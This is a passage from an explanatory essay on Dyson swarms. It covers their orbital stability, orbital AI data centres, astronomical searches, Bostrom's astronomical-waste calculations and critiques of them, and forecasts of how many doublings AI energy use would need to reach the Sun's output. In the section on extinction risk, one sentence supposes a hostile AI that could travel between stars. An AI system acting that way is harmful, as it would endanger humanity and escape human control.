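The 2.3 days is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Lacki's simulation assumes that everything is evenly mixed and collides at one speed. It also assumes collectors about 2.5 times as tough as present satellites. Better materials would not solve the problem, because chemical bonds limit how much energy any ordinary material can absorb. Even at that limit, Lacki's formula gives a lifetime of only about two months. A sparser swarm would last longer, about eight months if it covered 1 percent of the sphere.

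Random orbits are the worst case, and builders could choose better ones. Two circular orbits of the same size around a star always cross, so each belt of collectors needs its own distance from the star. Lacki proposes tilting each belt only slightly relative to its neighbours, so that stray collectors would collide at low speed. This arrangement becomes difficult in a dense swarm, because a million belts spread through a region 1 au thick would be only 150 km apart.

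Ordered orbits also become disordered without maintenance. Jupiter's gravity would gradually stretch the steeply tilted ones into ellipses, and Lacki finds that this would destroy an untended swarm at 1 au within a few hundred thousand years. Orbits between about 0.04 and 0.2 au are more stable, which suits the small, hot swarms that make the best use of mass. But collisions there are faster, and uneven heating can push thin collectors off course.

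Active guidance would need no propellant, because collectors could steer by reflecting sunlight in a chosen direction. A collector weighing a tonne per square metre could change its speed this way by up to 0.14 km per second every thousand years, and correcting the early effects of Jupiter takes only about 0.3 km per second over tens of thousands of years. The guidance would have to be reliable, because if it failed across a dense swarm of crossing orbits, the operators might have only days to restore it. They would have far longer in a well-ordered swarm.

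### Swarms that stand still

Collectors could avoid crossing orbits by hovering instead. A sheet at exactly the threshold weight can hover because sunlight pushes it outward as strongly as gravity pulls it inward. McInnes calls a swarm of such sheets a Dyson bubble. Far from the star, the two forces balance at every distance, so a slight push sets a hovering mirror drifting. Close to the star, the balance is unstable.

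McInnes found that a dense bubble could stabilise itself. The inner mirrors shade the outer ones, so the push of sunlight falls off faster with distance than gravity does. A mirror that drifts outwards receives too little light and falls back, and one that drifts inwards receives more and is pushed back out. As the star slowly brightened, the bubble could settle at a larger size. Lacki estimates that without this shading, the Sun's brightening would clear a bubble away in about 100,000 years.

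McInnes tested stability only against small disturbances, in a uniform cloud with a simple treatment of scattered light. In some cases the scattered light made the outer edge unstable, although the cloud's own gravity helped hold the cloud together. Weight is a bigger limitation for computing. In this model, a mirror shaded by an optical depth of 1 must weigh about 0.56 grams per square metre, 2.7 times less than an unshaded one. Aluminium film can be lighter than that, but it would leave very little mass for computers and radiators.

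For orbiting swarms, McInnes identifies combinations of distance and weight at which a single reflector's orbit is stable. Reflectors in stable orbits could still collide, but he suggests that light pressure could hold their orbits in parallel planes, where they need not cross.

### Data centres in orbit

The closest engineering to a swarm now under way is the effort to put AI data centres in Earth orbit. SpaceX has applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Google's Project Suncatcher is a research programme to fly its AI chips on solar-powered satellites that are close enough together to exchange data by laser.

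Heat, mass and networking all limit such systems, and the physicist Slava Turyshev has analysed the three together. A flat radiator at 60 °C emits about 1,400 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so a satellite using 100 kilowatts needs at least 70 square metres of radiator. It also needs about 300 square metres of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. Both areas are within the reach of present engineering, but the mass has to be launched from the Earth.

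If a million satellites used 100 kilowatts each, an assumed round figure, they would consume 10^11 watts. That is about half a percent of humanity's present energy supply and one part in 4 × 10^15 of the Sun's output. Consumption would have to double 52 times to match the Sun's full output. Most of that growth could not happen near the Earth, since even a complete shell 2,000 km above the ground would intercept less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Orbital data centres could show whether computers work cheaply in space, but they do not test mining, manufacturing or self-replication away from the Earth. They do face the collision problem on a small scale, and Lacki thinks a cascade of collisions has probably already begun in Earth orbit.

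### What searches have found

Astronomers have looked for completed Dyson spheres since the infrared satellite IRAS surveyed the sky in the 1980s. Wright's review describes a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates, and a wider search whose four best candidates were probably distant red giants. Dust around stars also glows in the infrared, so finding a bright source is much easier than showing that it is artificial.

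Project Hephaistos, a more recent search, examined about five million stars and found seven Dyson sphere candidates. Astronomers have since attributed many of them to dusty galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars and add their own infrared light.

A confirmed Dyson sphere would prove that one can be built, but failing to find any is weak evidence that one cannot. A search of five million stars covers only about 0.002 percent of those in the Milky Way. Suppose that one star in a thousand hosts a swarm at some point, and that each swarm lasts a million years of the star's ten-billion-year life. A perfect search of five million stars would find 0.5 swarms on average, so finding none would be unsurprising. Real searches are also less sensitive to small or cold swarms. A swarm at 12 K glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 240 microns, far beyond the 22-micron limit of WISE, the infrared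 satellite that many recent searches have used.

The absence of swarms would be stronger evidence against their feasibility if we had independent evidence that many civilisations had the time and desire to build them. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that spreading between galaxies is easy enough for civilisations from millions of galaxies to have reached ours by now. If they are right, we need to explain why we see no sign of such civilisations, and one possible reason is that they are extremely rare.

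## How to use the ceiling in arguments about AI and the long-term future

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known argument that treats Dyson spheres as computers. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could build such computers around all the stars in its region of the universe, and he estimated how many lives it would forgo with each second of delay.

### Bostrom's calculation

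The estimate uses these inputs:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars.
- Each star could power 10^42 operations per second, Bradbury's figure for a Matrioshka brain.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second, and simulating its surroundings adds little.

Multiplying the number of stars by the operations each can support, then dividing by the operations one mind needs, gives 10^38 minds running at once. If each life lasts a century, or 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives. Bostrom put the figure at about 10^29. For readers who prefer not to count simulated people, he assumed instead that a star could support 10^10 biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean about 10^14 fewer lives.

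The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, although both use the same stars. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, sets out the ingredients of such calculations in a general form, which amounts to

minds = P × f × η / C,

where P is the power, f is the share of it spent on thinking, η is the number of operations per joule and C is the number of operations per second that a brain performs. Physicists know P for the Sun to better than 1 percent. The other terms are much less certain. With Bradbury's hardware and Bostrom's figure for the brain, the Sun could run 10^25 minds. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations per second, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and substituting it raises the answer to 10^27. Replacing Bradbury's hardware with an AI chip that performs 10^12 operations per joule then lowers it to 4 × 10^23.

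### What the size of the loss does and doesn't affect

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity survives to settle space than about how soon it does so. This conclusion does not depend on the star figure. Suppose a civilisation could sustain N lives at a time for T years, and has a probability p of surviving long enough to start. Its expected future is then pNT years of life. A delay of d years costs pNd, while raising the chance of survival by Δp gains ΔpNT. The two are equal when

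d = T × Δp / p.

N has cancelled out. If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay, which matches Bostrom's statement that it would be worth over 10 million. Using 10^47 operations per star instead of 10^42, or biological humans instead of simulated minds, does not change the answer.

N does matter when someone compares preventing extinction with another good, such as saving lives today. Over a billion years, Bostrom's 10^38 simultaneous minds add up to 10^45 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^30 would then save 10^15 lives in expectation. With 10^23 biological humans alive at once, the same reduction would save one. An argument that a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs any ordinary charity may therefore depend entirely on the assumed hardware. It also requires multiplying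 tiny probabilities by enormous values, which many philosophers reject.

Another objection comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off, so the 10^29 lives per second no longer count. Bostrom replied that extinction would also kill everyone alive, and that people who survived until the technology arrived might have very long and good lives. He accepted that on this view speed matters as well as safety. With 8 billion people now alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is roughly equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced technology could have prevented all of those deaths, reducing extinction risk by one point would justify only about 16 months of delay.

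The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), accepted for the sake of argument that future lives count, but questioned how long the future would last. In his simplest model, civilisation faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20 percent. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv, because the later risks remain. Removing all of it therefore adds only one century's worth of value, and cutting it from 20 to 19 percent adds about five years' worth.

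This objection affects Bostrom's ranking as well as his total, since it replaces his billion years with a few centuries. The usual reply is that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will later fall, but it would have to fall a long way. With a long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the expected future is about a million years, and a one-point cut in risk is worth roughly 10,000 years of delay. For that cut to be worth 10 million years of delay again, the long-run risk would have to be about 1 in 10 million per century. Settling many stars would protect people against a disaster on one planet, but less well against a hostile AI that could also travel between stars.

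All these calculations also assume that future lives would be worth living. If those lives were mostly bad, a larger N would make the future worse.

### How many doublings away is the Sun's output?

Forecasters use the ceiling to ask when AI's growing energy use would reach it. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. The Sun's output is 7 × 10^15 times larger, so data centres would have to double their consumption about 53 times to match it.

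| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to the Sun's output | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 1% | 3,700 years | 5700 |
| 23 years | 3% | 1,200 years | 3260 |
| 5 years | 15% | 260 years | 2290 |
| 2 years | 41% | 105 years | 2130 |
| 1 year | 100% | 53 years | 2080 |
| 1 month | 4,100-fold | 4.4 years | 2029 |

The date when growth would reach the ceiling depends little on the starting point. If the estimate for 2025 is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. Starting from humanity's total energy use instead still leaves 44 doublings. The date depends mostly on the doubling time and on whether growth could continue at that pace for so long. For comparison, the number of transistors on a leading processor has doubled about 26 times since 1971.

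### The case for fast growth

Damon Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. US government tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder combined these with data on equipment and its wear, added the cost of robots and computers, and calculated the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvested everything it produced. With present manufacturing methods, the economy could double in about a year, or in around two years with moderate consumption. He notes that this agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

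Energy could grow faster still. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026) describes solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25, which would need far less material. Within about ten days, they would generate as much energy as it took to make them. With factories and transport included, the power system could double every ten days to a month. This limit on growth applies only to power generation. Binder says robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, could hold back the rest of the economy.

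His calculations also apply only on Earth. Covering all the land with these panels would yield about 6 × 10^15 watts, which is 17 doublings above what data centres consume now. The other 36 doublings would need industry in space, for which nobody has input-output tables. The scheme for dismantling Mercury would supply many of those doublings, and its assumptions imply that the collectors double about every six months.

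In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) assumed that humanity's total energy supply would grow at 15 percent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use. (Smith works for Blue Origin, which has an interest in moving industry into space.) They write that AI could collapse millennia into decades, but their formula gives about 200 years to reach the Sun's output. AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so it would be more consistent to apply its growth rate to data centres alone, which gives about 240 years. In their model, the total energy supply could not keep growing at this rate on Earth. If the energy came from fusion or fuels, waste heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water after 67 years.

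Garrett's *SETI's blind spot* (2026) assumes that technology doubles every five years in the early AI era, and in under a year once superhuman AI drives progress. If data centres' energy use doubled every five years, it would reach the Sun's output in about 260 years. However, Garrett built the model to estimate how long alien civilisations stay detectable, and it doubles a general "technological level" that he does not convert to watts. His earlier paper, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), supports the five-year figure with improvements in AI models and computer chips, which can lower the energy needed for a task. The model therefore gives little independent support for a date when data centres would reach the Sun's output.

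Elon Musk has made harnessing the Sun's output a stated goal. When he merged his AI company xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, he described orbital data centres as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to eNCA's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers*. Business Chief's *Inside Elon Musk's Strategic SpaceX-xAI Merger* quotes his longer-term plan for factories on the Moon to launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". One percent of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^24 watts. Launching 1,000 terawatts a year would take 3.8 billion years to reach that, even if no satellite ever wore out. Reaching it in a century would require launching nearly 40 million times as much each year on average. The plan therefore depends on decades of further exponential growth after the lunar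 factories are running.

### The case against

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder answers that these forecasts implicitly assume AI will not automate the whole economy. This identifies the disagreement well, but full automation would make rapid growth possible without guaranteeing it. In the comments on his work, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that the owners of AI might compete in arms races or try to remake the world according to an ideology. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* includes among Binder's themes the idea that competition makes restraint unstable. Arms races and ideology are possible motives for building a Dyson sphere, but they are much harder to forecast than factory output.

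Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, points to slowing scientific progress, the approaching end of Moore's law and technologies that cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient. But if chips stopped improving while demand for computation kept growing, energy use would rise faster. Nachtrieb and Smith list other factors that could slow growth, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of human-written text for training AI.

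Energy use might also level off. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Vidal (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, observe that growth in population and energy use may keep slowing until it reaches zero. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) extrapolates growth since 1975 and reaches Type I, the planetary level on Kardashev's scale, only around 2500.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It fits a straight line to six decades of data on energy production and concludes that humanity would need about 120,000 times the present age of the universe to reach Type II. The paper also rejects Kardashev's assumption of 1 percent annual growth on statistical grounds, but it puts the actual rate above 1 percent. Nachtrieb and Smith give an average of 2.1 percent from 1964 to 2024. Kardashev's rate was too low for this period, but that is not evidence that growth is linear. Sixty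 years of data also contain fewer than two doublings, so they are poor evidence for any claim about the next 44 doublings, optimistic or pessimistic.

### Larger sources of energy

A civilisation could exceed the Sun's output by spreading to other stars, but this would not sustain fast exponential growth for long. For its energy supply to grow exponentially at a rate r, the boundary of a settled sphere of radius R must move outward at rR/3. At 15 percent a year, the boundary would have to move faster than light once R passed 20 light-years. On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the civilisation would reach that limit, with the power of some 130 Suns, only about 33 years after it had used the Sun's whole output. After that, its energy supply could grow no faster than the cube of time. At 1 percent a year, exponential growth could continue for 1,300 years after the civilisation had used the Sun's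 whole output.

Matter also contains much more energy than stars release. The Sun's mass-energy, from E = mc², is 1.8 × 10^47 joules. In 10 billion years it will emit about 1.2 × 10^44 joules, or 0.07 percent of this, because fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 percent of its mass-energy and the Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it becomes a red giant. Universe Today reports that Haqq-Misra and his colleagues therefore describe a "luminosity limit" that a civilisation might exceed by using a star's mass directly.

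Black holes could release far more of this energy. Gas spiralling into one heats up and radiates about 6 percent of its mass-energy if the hole is not spinning, and up to 42 percent if it spins as fast as possible. At 10 percent, a mass of gas equal to the Sun could supply the Sun's present output for 1.5 trillion years, or much more power for a shorter time.

*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) considers computers around supermassive black holes of a million to a billion solar masses. Gas falling into these can radiate 10^37 to 10^40 watts, at least 26 billion times the Sun's output. The heat is a serious obstacle because a radiator at 300 K would have to sit about 3 light-years from a hole of a million solar masses feeding at full rate. A message across the computer would then take years, and catching all the light at that distance would need about 40 billion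 times the collector area of a swarm at 1 au. Curtis and colleagues suggest that such a system might work as a loose federation of minds instead of a single one.

### Should a civilisation save its energy?

For a civilisation with a fixed store of energy, the total amount of computation may matter more than the rate. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2016) that a civilisation wanting the most computation should store its resources and wait. They called this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of animals. The sky is now at 2.7 K, and in roughly a trillion years it will approach a floor of about 10^−30 K set by the accelerating expansion of space. Each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. By this reasoning,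 a civilisation that ran a Dyson sphere today would give up nearly all the computation it could eventually do with that energy.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument assumes a computer can dispose of entropy only by radiating heat into the sky. A computer can also transfer entropy to any physical system that is not yet fully disordered. The simplest example is swapping a used bit for a blank one from another memory, which clears the computer's memory and uses up one bit of order elsewhere, whatever the temperature of the sky. The present universe contains vast reservoirs of such order, and waiting does not increase the number of bits they can absorb.

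The reply seems right about the physics, and it removes the supposed 10^30-fold gain from waiting. There is still reason to avoid waste, because each reservoir can absorb only so much entropy. Garrett adds that even a dormant civilisation would need some working infrastructure to monitor and maintain its stores. The reply also implies that a civilisation could exceed the limits on erasing bits with sunlight by drawing on other reservoirs until they ran out.
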